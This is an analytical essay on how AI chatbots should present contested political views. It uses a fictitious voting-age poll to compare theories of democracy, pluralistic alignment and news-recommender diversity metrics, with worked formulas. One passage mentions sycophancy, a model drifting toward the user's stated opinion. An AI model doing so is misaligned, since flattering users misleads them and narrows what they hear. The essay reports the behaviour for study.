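# Which theory of democracy should govern viewpoint pluralism in AI answers

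## Why a pluralist answer needs a theory of democracy behind it

Many people now take political and moral questions to AI chatbots. Some of these questions have a correct answer, but on others informed people disagree because they hold different values or weigh the evidence differently, and facts alone do not settle the matter. On these contested questions, a chatbot has to choose which views to include, how much room to give each, and what tone to take towards them. Viewpoint pluralism is how an answer, or a system's answers as a whole, handles these different views. Political theorists have long argued about what public debate should do for citizens, and their theories of democracy imply conflicting ways to write such an answer.

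### The voting age as a test question

Should a country lower its voting age to 16? Suppose a pollster puts the question to adult voters and gets this result (the shares are fictitious):

| Position | Share of adult voters |
|---|---|
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 50% |
| Lower it to 16 for all elections | 30% |
| Lower it to 16 for local elections only | 15% |
| Abolish the age limit | 5% |

Britain is debating whether to lower the voting age. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) describes a bill that would give 16-year-olds the vote in all UK elections, partly on the grounds that decisions taken today will affect young people for their entire lives. Amendments to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would keep the voting age at 18 for House of Commons elections, set it at 17 instead of 16, or require a referendum. Austria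 and Brazil let 16-year-olds vote in all elections and Germany lets them vote in only some, according to *Extending the voting age to 16*, a page by the Electoral Reform Society, a British group that campaigns for the change.

The poll covers only adult voters, so it leaves out the 16-year-olds whom the change would affect most. They would not necessarily support it, since ITV News (2025) reported a survey in which half of 16- and 17-year-olds opposed lowering the age. Public opinion can also change. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed votes at 16 before Scotland introduced them, and 60% supported them afterwards. A model that allocated space by popularity would have favoured one side before the reform and the other after it, even if nobody had found a better argument in between.

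### What "be diverse" leaves open

If a developer tells its model only to be diverse on contested questions, the instruction is too vague to follow. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, an article about the software that picks news stories for readers, points out that diversity means nothing until someone says what should be diverse. An answer on the voting age could draw on diverse sources but present only one viewpoint, for example by citing six newspapers that all want to keep it at 18.

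Putting a number on diversity doesn't remove the difficulty. Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define the diversity of a collection of documents as the average distance between pairs of them:

$$div(D) = \frac{1}{|D|\,(|D|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} dist(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of documents, and the distance runs from 0 for two documents that are alike to 1 for two with nothing in common. Their example has four articles about climate or immigration, each framed in terms of health, culture, security or the economy, with topic and frame counting equally. Varying only the topics gives a diversity of 0.33, varying only the frames gives 0.42, and varying both gives 0.75. But these figures depend on distances chosen by hand by the two researchers, who put health and culture, for instance, at half the maximum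 distance. The voting-age positions raise the same problem, because no formula settles whether "16 for local elections only" is closer to "16 for all elections", since both give 16-year-olds a vote, or to "keep 18", since both deny them a say in who governs the country.

Judging whether an answer is pluralist also requires a standard to compare it with. Karppinen's *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity* sets out four that the media scholar Denis McQuail distinguished. Reflection gives each view room in proportion to its support, so the voting-age answer would split 50/30/15/5. Equality gives each of the four positions a quarter. Openness values new and unfamiliar ideas for their own sake, which favours abolition. Choice concerns the range of options open to the individual, so a lopsided answer would be acceptable as long as the user could easily get a different one. These standards conflict.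 Moving from reflection to equality gives abolition five times the room and cuts "keep 18" in half. Karppinen also observes that reflection tends to reinforce the existing balance of power.

Courts have also had to choose among these standards. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) discusses a 2012 broadcasting case against Italy in which the European Court of Human Rights wanted programme content to reflect the variety of opinions in society as far as possible. This is close to McQuail's standard of reflection, though the court had overall output in mind rather than each programme.

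The question of purpose underlies both difficulties. Karppinen uses "diversity" as a descriptive term for variety in sources, opinions, staff or anything else that can be counted, and "pluralism" for the view that such variety is worth having. Anyone who holds that view needs to explain how variety serves democracy or some other value. A developer can therefore measure an answer's diversity perfectly and still not know whether it should have been more or less diverse. *Media Diversity and the Politics of Criteria* (2017) warns that the growth of diversity measurement in European media policy has obscured the political questions. A company that gives every view equal room because equal room is easy to count has taken a political position, probably without noticing.

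The purpose of pluralism does not always have to come from a theory of democracy. As Karppinen allows, people also value diversity because it breeds toleration or new ideas. But for questions about how people should govern themselves, democracy is the obvious place to look, and media scholars have mostly looked there. Urkens et al. state explicitly in *Threat or menace to media pluralism* that the form of media pluralism one wants follows from the form of democracy one prefers.

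### Four views of citizens and debate

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes the liberal, participatory and deliberative theories of democracy. The agonistic theory comes mainly from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe.

- Liberal theorists see citizens as free individuals who decide for themselves what to read, and whose main political act is to vote. Public debate is a marketplace where groups and ideas compete for support, and people may ignore most of it so long as they know enough at election time.
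- Participatory theorists see citizens as active members of a community who owe it some attention and effort. Public debate should show them all the significant interests in their society and move them to take part.
- Deliberative theorists think that citizens form and revise their opinions by exchanging reasons, so nobody's preferences count as fixed in advance. Public debate is the forum where people meet views that conflict with their own, as equals who are ready to listen.
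- Agonistic theorists think that some political conflict is permanent, and that citizens are adversaries in it who accept each other's right to take part. Public debate should make the conflict productive by keeping every apparent consensus, and the power behind it, open to challenge.

These are ideal types, and actual theorists fit them loosely. The border between the deliberative and agonistic theories is also disputed. The media theorist Lincoln Dahlberg has objected that Mouffe reads Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most associated with deliberation, too narrowly, and that Habermas's account allows more contestation than she acknowledges.

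### An answer is not a list of articles

Helberger and most others who have connected these theories to software had news recommenders in mind, which select a few items from a much larger pool. Their ideas need to be adapted for a chatbot, as the formula above shows. A single answer is a collection of one document, so $|D| - 1$ is zero and the average distance is undefined. Reiter-Haas and Lex recognize this problem and conclude that when a system shows only one item, the diversity has to be inside the item, in its sources or its content. A model has to build that balance sentence by sentence, while an editor can improve a list by swapping one article for another.

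An AI answer also presents every side in one voice. When two newspaper columnists argue for and against votes at 16, the reader can hear the difference in their conviction, but an AI answer paraphrases both in the same even prose. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Compared with a GPT model answering from memory, the same model with web search used 40% fewer of them, and Google's AI Overviews used 60% fewer. The GPT model was small and is now old, and the queries ranged from sport to politics, so the exact figures are weak evidence about contested questions today. The mechanism is more general, though, because the system's writing now determines how sure an answer sounds, whatever the sources sounded like.

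A recommender also selects from a fixed pool of articles, so an auditor can see which ones it left out, whereas a model composes its text and leaves no such pool to inspect. Abiri and Towfigh argue that this undercuts the law on viewpoint pluralism, which assumes that diverse content already exists and only needs a channel to the public, and that an editor makes choices a regulator can review. They also make a much bigger claim, that training fixes the majority's way of knowing as a default that later adjustments cannot remove. They argue this from the design of the models and do not test it.

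Readers cannot see the alternatives an AI answer leaves out either, whereas someone who skips a headline knows that it was there. Potthast, in *Conversational Search* (2020), noted that voice assistants usually did not even convey that answers beyond the first existed. Links to sources are of limited help, since Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. However, *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) reports that people notice a one-sided or incomplete response more easily than a factual error. They are probably best at noticing a missing view when they already know about it. Almost anyone would notice if an answer on the voting age left out "keep 18", but few would notice if it left out abolishing the age limit.

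Finally, a chat is a private conversation that can continue. A user may state an opinion in the first line, and the model may drift towards it, which is known as sycophancy. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and co-workers in which conversational search increased selective exposure, people's habit of seeking out what they already agree with, most strongly when the system reinforced the user's view. But a user can also ask a chatbot who else disagrees, which a reader can't ask of a front page. Reiter-Haas and Lex would judge a chat like a feed, by the spread of views over several turns. If they are right, a first answer that presents two positions is acceptable when the third and fourth come up later, unless most people stop reading after the first answer.

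### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers' own vocabulary for pluralism comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. It requires a single answer to cover all the reasonable views. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. On the voting age, such an answer would set out "keep 18", "16 for all elections" and "16 for local elections only". It would also include abolishing the voting age if the cut-off for support were 3%, but not if it were 10%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance, and suggest that the answer could state how much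 support each view has.

Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective when a user asks for it. If someone asks for the case for abolishing the age limit, the model argues it as supporters would, wholeheartedly and without returning to its usual position. A developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "young people" invites caricature.

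Distributional pluralism concerns many answers at once: views should appear as often as they do in a chosen population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and the right side is how often people in the reference group $g$ give it. If 1,000 users asked about the voting age, about 500 would get an answer in favour of 18, 300 an answer for 16 in all elections, 150 the local compromise and 50 abolition. The whole set would match the poll, and each user would have read one view. This seems a strange way to inform a voter, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend the property mainly for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey.

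A model cannot easily do all of this together. If every user gets the same overview of four positions, the answers cannot also vary in the proportions of the poll. The choice of population is a further complication, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as a separate decision. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer some option. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%. Likewise, a model could match the voting-age poll while attributing pensioners' opinions to people in their twenties, and even a perfect match would leave out the 16-year-olds.

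Sorensen and colleagues define these behaviours by what a model does, and say they are not trying to settle to whom or to what it should be aligned. They expect different definitions to suit different uses. But leaving the question open isn't neutral, because training can change the views a model expresses even if its developer never chose a distribution of views. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models from 2023 before and after the training that makes them helpful and safe, the trained versions had mostly moved further from human opinion. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from the spread of American survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 would be a perfect match.

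A developer choosing how an AI should answer a question about the voting age needs some idea of what the person asking is doing as a citizen, and the four theories of democracy disagree about that. Designers of news recommenders faced the same choice earlier and turned the theories into five metrics.

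## How news researchers turned theories of democracy into metrics

### From models of democracy to news recommenders

Media scholars were comparing theories of democracy long before news sites personalised their front pages. In 2002 Ferree and three co-authors described four models of the public sphere, and in 2005 Strömbäck asked what each of four models of democracy requires of journalism. The requirements differ sharply. Strömbäck, as quoted by Helberger, thought that expecting everyone to keep up with the news is "to demand too much" on a modest view of citizenship, while on a participatory view the media should frame politics so that people want to take part.

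Helberger extended this work to recommenders, classifying them by how they use data about readers. A liberal recommender uses the data to give people what they want, and lets them change its settings. A participatory one might detect that someone reads only about celebrities and nudge them towards some politics. A deliberative one identifies arguments a reader hasn't encountered and recommends those. Personalisation therefore has a use under all three theories, although critics often treat it as a threat to public debate.

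In *Recommenders with a Mission*, Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2021) turned the typology into five metrics. The team, which included Helberger, combined computer scientists, communication scholars and media lawyers. They credit her with four theories, the fourth being the critical model, a family of theories that stress power and exclusion. But she worked out only three and wrote that her article only briefly touched on critical theory. The critical model is the closest of the four to agonism, so the agonistic theory has the least developed basis in this line of work. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) posted an earlier version as a preprint under the same title, and it differs from the published one in a few revealing places.

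### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the missing view

Two of the five metrics, calibration and representation, rest on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of category $x$ in the reference distribution, and $Q(x)$ is its share in what the reader gets. The sum is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. If the reference is the voting-age poll, with its 50/30/15/5 split, an answer that gives each position a quarter of its space scores 0.35.

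The formula fails when an answer omits a view. Suppose an answer leaves out abolition and gives its 5% to the local compromise, for a split of 50/30/20/0. The last term now divides 0.05 by zero, and the score is infinite. It would also be infinite if the answer left out the position that half the public holds, so a small omission gets the same score as a huge one.

The usual fix is smoothing, which mixes a tiny share $\alpha$ of the reference into the answer so that no view's share is exactly zero. The answer without abolition then scores 0.27 if $\alpha$ is 0.01, 0.44 if it is 0.001, and 0.60 if it is 0.0001, while the equal answer stays at about 0.35. The choice of $\alpha$, which most engineers would make without much thought, therefore determines whether leaving out a minority view scores better or worse than giving it five times its share.

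### The five metrics

Calibration measures how closely recommendations match a particular user:

$$\text{Calibration}(r,q) = \sum_c r(c \mid u)\,\log \frac{r(c \mid u)}{\tilde q(c \mid u)}$$

The letter $u$ stands for the user and $c$ for a category, which can be a topic or a level of difficulty. $r(c \mid u)$ is that category's share of what the user has read before, and $\tilde q(c \mid u)$ is its smoothed share of the recommendations. A score of zero means a perfect match, and scores have no upper limit. Because a near-empty category can produce a very large score, Vrijenhoek and colleagues take the median over all users. They note that the formula suits categories better than numbers such as reading difficulty. The metric also uses past reading as a measure of preference, which is a deeper weakness because earlier recommendations shaped what people read.

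Fragmentation measures how little overlap there is between the stories shown to different users. It starts from a formula for the similarity of two ranked lists:

$$\text{Fragmentation} = 1 - (1-s)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} s^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of stories that the two users' lists have in common down to position $d$. $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives more weight to the top of the list. A score of 0 means both users see the same stories, and 1 means they share none. The system's score is the average over all pairs of users, which is hard to compute because a million users make almost 500 billion pairs. The metric also counts stories and ignores viewpoints, so two people who read opposing coverage of votes at 16 count as not fragmented at all.

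Activation is meant to capture whether content moves people to act:

$$\text{Activation}(p,q) = \frac{|\text{polarity}(q)| - |\text{polarity}(p)|}{2}$$

Sentiment software rates each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The formula drops the sign, averages the results over the recommendations and over the pool of available articles, subtracts the pool's average from the recommendations' average, and halves the difference. A positive score means the recommendations are more emotional than the pool, and a negative score means they are calmer. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but halving the difference limits it to −0.5 to 0.5. They admit that emotional writing is only a stand-in for its effect on readers, because anger makes some people act and others turn away.

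Representation compares the opinions a user sees with those in the pool:

$$\text{Representation}(p,q) = \sum_o p(o)\,\log \frac{p(o)}{\tilde q(o \mid u)}$$

The letter $o$ stands for an opinion, $p(o)$ for its share of the pool, and $\tilde q(o \mid u)$ for its smoothed share of what user $u$ gets. A low score is always the aim, but the theories differ in the shares they use for $p$. Reflective representation uses the actual shares, equal representation gives every opinion the same share, and inverse representation gives less common opinions larger shares. In strict inverse proportion to the poll, abolishing the age limit would get 62.5% of the space and keeping 18 about 6%. The formula treats all opinions as equally different from one another, so the score doesn't depend on whether an answer replaces "16 for local elections" with a similar opinion or with its opposite. Software also struggles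 to identify opinions in text, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest counting mentions of political parties for now.

Alternative voices is about who speaks:

$$\text{Alternative voices} = \frac{q^+/p^+}{q^-/p^-}$$

$q^+$ counts mentions of people from minority or marginalised groups in the recommendations, and $p^+$ counts them in the pool. $q^-$ and $p^-$ do the same for everyone else. A value of 1 means that the recommendations keep the pool's balance. If the pool has 100 minority mentions and 900 others, and the recommendations have 5 and 15, the score is 3, because minority mentions were recommended at three times the rate of others. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that a value above 1 means more people from unprotected groups, which is backwards. Both the preprint and the published version contain this mistake, although elsewhere both explain correctly that a higher score means a larger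 minority presence. The bigger problem is that the metric counts mentions, so an article in which a minister attacks a minority can raise the score without quoting any of its members.

### A target for each theory

Vrijenhoek and colleagues then set out which value each theory calls for. These are the targets in the published version:

| Metric | Liberal theory | Participatory theory | Deliberative theory | Critical theory |
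|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration to the user's topics | High | Low | – | – |
| Calibration to the user's style | High | High | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | Medium | High |

The liberal column of the table has "high" in all three rows, but the word has two meanings. In the two calibration rows, it means well calibrated, which is a score near zero because the metric measures distance. In the fragmentation row, it means a score near one.

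Some cells in the table do not match the text. In both the preprint and the published version, the researchers write that the critical model needs low fragmentation, because the whole public should see the same imbalances of power, but they leave that cell blank. They also leave fragmentation out of the critical model in their instructions for media companies. They left the deliberative model's cell for alternative voices blank in the preprint, then changed it to "medium" in the published version and added a clause to the text to explain it.

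The table also differs from Helberger's account. She contrasted the inclusiveness and equality of participatory theory with the proportionality of the liberal model, and she thought it "perfectly logical" for a liberal recommender to favour popular ideas. In the table, proportional representation is instead the participatory target, and the liberal cell is empty. A participatory answer about the voting age would therefore give half its space to the "keep 18" view if it followed the table, and arguably much less if it followed Helberger.

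Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn against reading too much into the metrics. They borrow the term "formalism trap" for the mistake of thinking that a formula can settle the meaning of a contested social concept, and they write that it would be presumptuous to claim that theirs comes close. They want users of the metrics to disclose the data and methods behind every score and to treat the results as the start of a discussion. In the preprint, but not in the published version, they also acknowledge that none of the five metrics captures how much contestation a recommendation provokes, although provoking contestation is the purpose of recommendations under the critical model.

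### RADio: one scale and a ranked list

The five metrics were awkward to use together because their scales differed. Calibration had no upper limit, activation could be negative and alternative voices centred on 1. Only fragmentation accounted for the order of recommendations, although readers are far more likely to see the top of a list than the bottom. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) redefined all five as the distance between a feature's distribution in the recommendations and its distribution in some context. The context is the user's reading history for calibration, another user's recommendations for fragmentation, and the article pool for the other three.

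They also replaced Kullback-Leibler divergence with a relative, Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with $M$, the average of the two. $M$ is zero only where both distributions are zero, so a missing view no longer makes the score infinite. The result lies between 0 and 1, and RADio uses its square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance. On this scale, the answer that leaves out abolition is 0.17 from the poll, and the answer that gives every position a quarter is 0.31 from it. Leaving out a view held by 5% therefore counts as a smaller departure from the poll than weighting all positions equally, whereas Kullback-Leibler divergence with $\alpha$ at 0.001 counts it as a larger one.

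In an extended version, RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) write that Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence rank algorithms in the same order. Their results mostly support this. One exception is representation, where a recommender that picks the most-clicked articles comes closest to the pool under Kullback-Leibler but third-closest under Jensen-Shannon. The gaps are tiny, but anyone running a political audit would still have to justify choosing one divergence over the other.

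To account for order, RADio gives each item a weight:

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}_{i \in x}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{R_i}$$

$R_i$ is the position of item $i$ in the list, and $\mathbf{1}_{i \in x}$ is 1 if the item belongs to category $x$ and 0 otherwise. The first item counts twice as much as the second and ten times as much as the tenth.

This common scale measures distance but not direction. The 2021 activation score showed whether recommendations were more or less emotional than the pool. RADio's version shows only how much they differ, so an unemotional selection from an emotional pool can score as high as the reverse. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a recommender on Danish news, also reads activation as a difference without direction. But RADio keeps the old targets of "low" for the deliberative theory and "high" for the critical one. A deliberative recommender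 could now meet its target with highly emotional articles if the pool was equally emotional.

Representation has the same problem. In 2021 the researchers advised critical recommenders to invert the reference distribution and aim for a score near zero. In 2024 Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote that a small section of a news site called, for example, "A different perspective" needs a high divergence from the pool. On the voting age, an answer in strict inverse proportion to the poll has a divergence of 0.62 from it. But an answer that presents only "keep 18", the most popular view, has a divergence of 0.56, so it looks far more critical than an answer that treats all four positions equally. The 2021 advice avoids this problem and seems clearly better.

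The metrics also change meaning as other researchers adopt them. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) calculates "alternative voices" by comparing the framing of recommended articles with that of articles the user has already read, so a metric about marginalised people no longer involves people. More such variants are likely because Vrijenhoek released simplified code in *RADio-* that makes the metrics easier to run.

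### What the metrics showed on real news

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried RADio on data from Microsoft's news site, collected from a million users in October and November 2019. They compared four personalised recommenders with one that picks the most-clicked articles and one that picks at random. All scores run from 0 (no difference from the context) to 1:

| Recommender | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
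|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four personalised | 0.57–0.58 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.18 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.04 |
| Most clicked | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The metrics distinguish random selection from the other recommenders, but they hardly distinguish the personalised systems from each other, so they give an editor who prefers one theory of democracy little reason to choose one algorithm over another. Random selection diverges the most from the pool of articles, although it should mirror it. The most-clicked recommender has a fragmentation score of 0.89, although one would expect it to show everyone the same news. This is probably because Microsoft had already chosen a short list of candidates for each visit, rarely more than 20, and the algorithms could only reorder it.

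The inputs were also crude. The software counted a person as a minority voice if it found their name in an article but could not link it to a Wikipedia page, which most people don't have. The researchers call this approach largely oversimplified, and they had no correct labels for checking the rest of the software. Small design choices also had large effects. When the researchers sorted articles into subcategories such as American football instead of broad categories such as sport, average calibration scores rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

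In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used the metrics to test whether a recommender could be steered. They worked with frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. An article on lowering the voting age to 16, for example, might treat it as a matter of fairness or of party advantage. Their system had a setting that ran from −1, which favours frames the user has seldom read, to 1, which favours familiar ones. They tested it on a Brazilian and a Danish news dataset.

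On the Brazilian data, turning the dial from 0 to −1 made the recommendations more diverse but less accurate. The distance between recommended frames and the user's history rose from 0.69 to 0.78, and the distance from the whole collection of articles rose from 0.45 to 0.50. Accuracy, the chance that the system ranks an article the user clicked above one they ignored, fell from 78% to 67%. On the Danish data, accuracy fell by about two points at a moderate setting and five at the strongest. The representation score on that data was highest, at 0.74, when the dial favoured familiar frames, and was 0.71 both at 0 and at full diversification, so treating a high score as a sign of diversity would have meant turning the dial towards familiar frames.

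Activation barely changed on either dataset. The frame labels were also unreliable: the software that assigned them was right for only 53% of a test set of Portuguese articles. Dattawad and colleagues acknowledge this and note that whether high divergence is good depends on the goal. Their experiment shows that a developer can steer such scores, but it did not test whether readers became better citizens.

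### From a list of articles to an AI answer

Four of the five metrics compare recommendations with a pool of articles or with the user's reading history. A news site can use its archive as the pool by default. An AI answer has no pool, so a chatbot developer has to openly choose another reference distribution, meaning a list of views with a share for each. Vrijenhoek and colleagues already suggest an outside reference for news, because a metric that compares a selection with a skewed pool cannot detect the skew. They propose that a news site could use its competitors' output or the strength of the parties in government. For the voting age, the reference could be the poll, an equal split or an inverse one.

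The ranked list also has to go. An auditor can divide an answer into passages, label each with the view it presents, and treat the passages as the items. The metrics then change as follows:

| Metric | What a news recommender compares | What an AI answer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Articles with the user's reading history | The answer's focus, style and difficulty with what this user has asked for |
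| Fragmentation | Stories shown to different users | Topics and events raised in answers to different users |
| Activation | Emotional intensity with that of the pool | Emotional intensity with a fixed standard, keeping the direction |
| Representation | Opinions with those in the pool | Each view's share of the answer with the reference distribution |
| Alternative voices | Mentions of minority people with those in the pool | Marginalised people as speakers or sources with a chosen share |

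The alternative voices metric transfers least well to AI answers, because many answers don't attribute their arguments to anyone and so have no speakers to count. An answer could set out the case for votes at 16 at length without quoting a 16-year-old.

The order of the passages matters more than one might expect. Take an answer with four paragraphs of equal length, one for each position, from the most popular to the least. RADio weights items by one over their position because people who browse the news look at very few of them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention a gentler discount, $1/\log_2(R_i+1)$, which researchers consider better for searches, where the user wants something specific and reads further. A question to a chatbot is more like a search. The same four paragraphs come out like this:

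| Weighting | Effective shares | Distance from the poll | Distance from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gentle discount | 39 / 25 / 20 / 17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| RADio's discount | 48 / 24 / 16 / 12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

With RADio's discount, an answer that gives every view the same number of words is closer to the participatory target than to the deliberative one. With the gentle discount, it is closer to the deliberative target. Reordering the paragraphs so that abolition came first and "keep 18" last would bring the answer to within 0.14 of the critical target under RADio's discount. Nobody has yet measured how readers' attention falls off within an AI answer well enough to settle which discount is right, so an auditor should report the score both with and without a discount.

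An auditor must also decide whether to score answers one at a time or together. In the preprint, Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote that each deliberative recommendation need not cover the full spectrum, as long as the whole set is complete and unbiased. The published version omits this, and the formula never allowed for it, because it scores each user's list separately and then averages the scores. The choice matters for distributional pluralism, which gives each user one view and matches the poll's proportions only across users. Its answers have zero distance from the poll when scored together, but an average distance of 0.66 when scored one at a time.

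## The liberal case: the answer should serve the user's own purposes

The news researchers' table of targets lists no target for representation under the liberal theory. A liberal would also leave that entry blank, because liberals think the user should decide how much room each view deserves.

### Why liberals leave the choice to the citizen

Suppose a student has to argue for votes at 16 in a school debate tomorrow and asks a chatbot for the strongest case. If it gives her a balanced overview of four positions, it replaces her idea of what she needs to know with its developer's, even though only she knows why she is asking. Helberger argues similarly that news readers may already have learned what they need from friends or from another part of the site, and that newsrooms are not the undisputed judges of what people need to know. Helberger even sees a use for filter bubbles, since someone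 who reads about only one subject may become an expert on it, and some liberal models of democracy give experts a prominent role.

For liberals, freedom of opinion includes freedom from being steered by others. Helberger writes that algorithms endanger liberal democracy if they nudge citizens against their will or manipulate their political choices. This applies even when the nudge is well meant, because on her account a liberal can rank privacy and autonomy above the wish to show people more diverse or more "valuable" content. A chatbot that added counterarguments to every political answer for the user's own good would violate this principle, unless the user could switch them off.

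Both arguments reflect a distrust of power over opinion, whether a government, a newspaper or a software company holds it. A company that chooses badly for millions of people gives them all the same mistake, whereas their own bad choices would differ and partly cancel out.

### Minimal, competitive and market versions

Liberals disagree about how much a citizen needs to know. Strömbäck's *In Search of a Standard* (2005) describes a minimal version, procedural democracy, in which free elections, free speech and the rule of law are worth defending in themselves. Citizens must respect these rules, but they needn't follow the news or even vote, as long as they could act if they became dissatisfied enough. Under this version, a model has almost no duties beyond answering the question and leaving people's rights intact, so it must not, for example, give a false deadline for registering to vote.

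Competitive democracy, which Strömbäck traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is more demanding. Political elites compete for votes, and citizens choose between them much as customers do. Voters who want to punish a bad government need to know what went wrong and who could have prevented it. Those who want to choose a programme need to know their own views, the parties' positions, and enough about politics to judge whether the promises are realistic. So if someone asks about votes at 16 just before an election, a good answer would report where each party stands and how it voted on the bill.

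Even this is a lot to ask of busy people, and the political scientist John Zaller proposed a lighter "burglar alarm" standard that lets people get on with their lives between alarms. Strömbäck quotes him as saying that journalists should draw attention to urgent problems in "excited and noisy tones", with room for parties and interest groups to express opposing views.

Ferree, Gamson and colleagues describe the market version in *Four models of the public sphere in modern democracies* (2002) and call it representative liberal theory. It treats public debate as a marketplace of ideas, in which any restriction on content is suspect. Coverage should be roughly proportional to a party's share of the vote or an organisation's membership, so a view may be left out for having few supporters but not for its content. Proportional coverage can differ from poll results. If the largest parties all backed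 votes at 16, coverage would favour the change even though half the adults in the fictitious poll oppose it. These liberals also want speakers to stay detached and civil, which is hard to reconcile with Zaller's noisy alarm. That conflict may be why the researchers' table has no liberal target for activation.

Liberals disagree more deeply about why citizens should do so little. Ferree and colleagues describe representative liberals as "realists" who think that most people are poorly informed and ill-equipped for politics, while Helberger's liberal trusts people to know what they need. If people are bad judges of what they need to know, it is hard to defend an AI model that gives them whatever they ask for. The case for serving the user's own purposes therefore depends on respect for autonomy, and the realists' low opinion of voters weakens that case.

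### What a liberal would ask of a model

The model should offer steerable pluralism, arguing for whatever perspective the user requests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, because it steers the model to one user's values. A liberal would want to distinguish personalisation from answering a request, because a profile inferred from someone's past chats is a guess rather than the user's own choice. Helberger warns that recommenders can misread the signals users give.

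The answer should also fit the user's level and interests. A 15-year-old and a constitutional lawyer who ask about the voting age should get different answers, and the resulting fragmentation doesn't trouble a liberal. But users need to be able to see and change the settings that produce these differences. Helberger thinks it would be fine if many people never changed them, provided that was their own choice.

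The model should also never refuse to present a lawful view. What is lawful varies by country. Ferree and colleagues point out that Germany prohibits Holocaust denial and the advocacy of Nazi views, while the United States formally excludes no ideas. Helberger's liberal recommender doesn't deliberately exclude any opinion, but it doesn't guarantee any opinion an audience either. A proposal to abolish the voting age might therefore never appear in a short default answer, even though the model would argue for it fully on request. But people can't request a view they have never heard of. A single line naming the positions left out would solve much of this problem and take little time to read.

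Finally, everyone should get reliable information about elections. Helberger accepts that everyone should probably receive some minimum of information, such as news of democratic, economic and social crises, and that the balance between what people want and what they need may shift at election time. A news site can put this minimum on its front page without changing its recommender. A chatbot has no front page and usually responds only to questions, so it is badly suited to alerting people to crises. Its developer would have to display election notices outside the chat or attach them to related answers. Voting dates and eligibility rules should be the same whatever perspective the user has chosen.

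### How faithfully models take up a perspective

Current models readily change their political positions when instructed to. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas, covering economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian positions at three strengths each. They put each persona in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each model then rated its agreement with 70 political statements, ten times per persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers.

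The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to span the political spectrum. The model figure is more informative, because a model whose answers stayed the same across personas would have raised it.

The strongest right-wing persona moved the models an average of 52 points on 0-to-100 scales, and the strongest left-wing persona moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the economic left and had further to move right, so the larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that models take up right-wing views more readily. The models ended 11 points from the right-wing extreme with the right-wing persona and 8 points from the left-wing extreme with the left-wing one.

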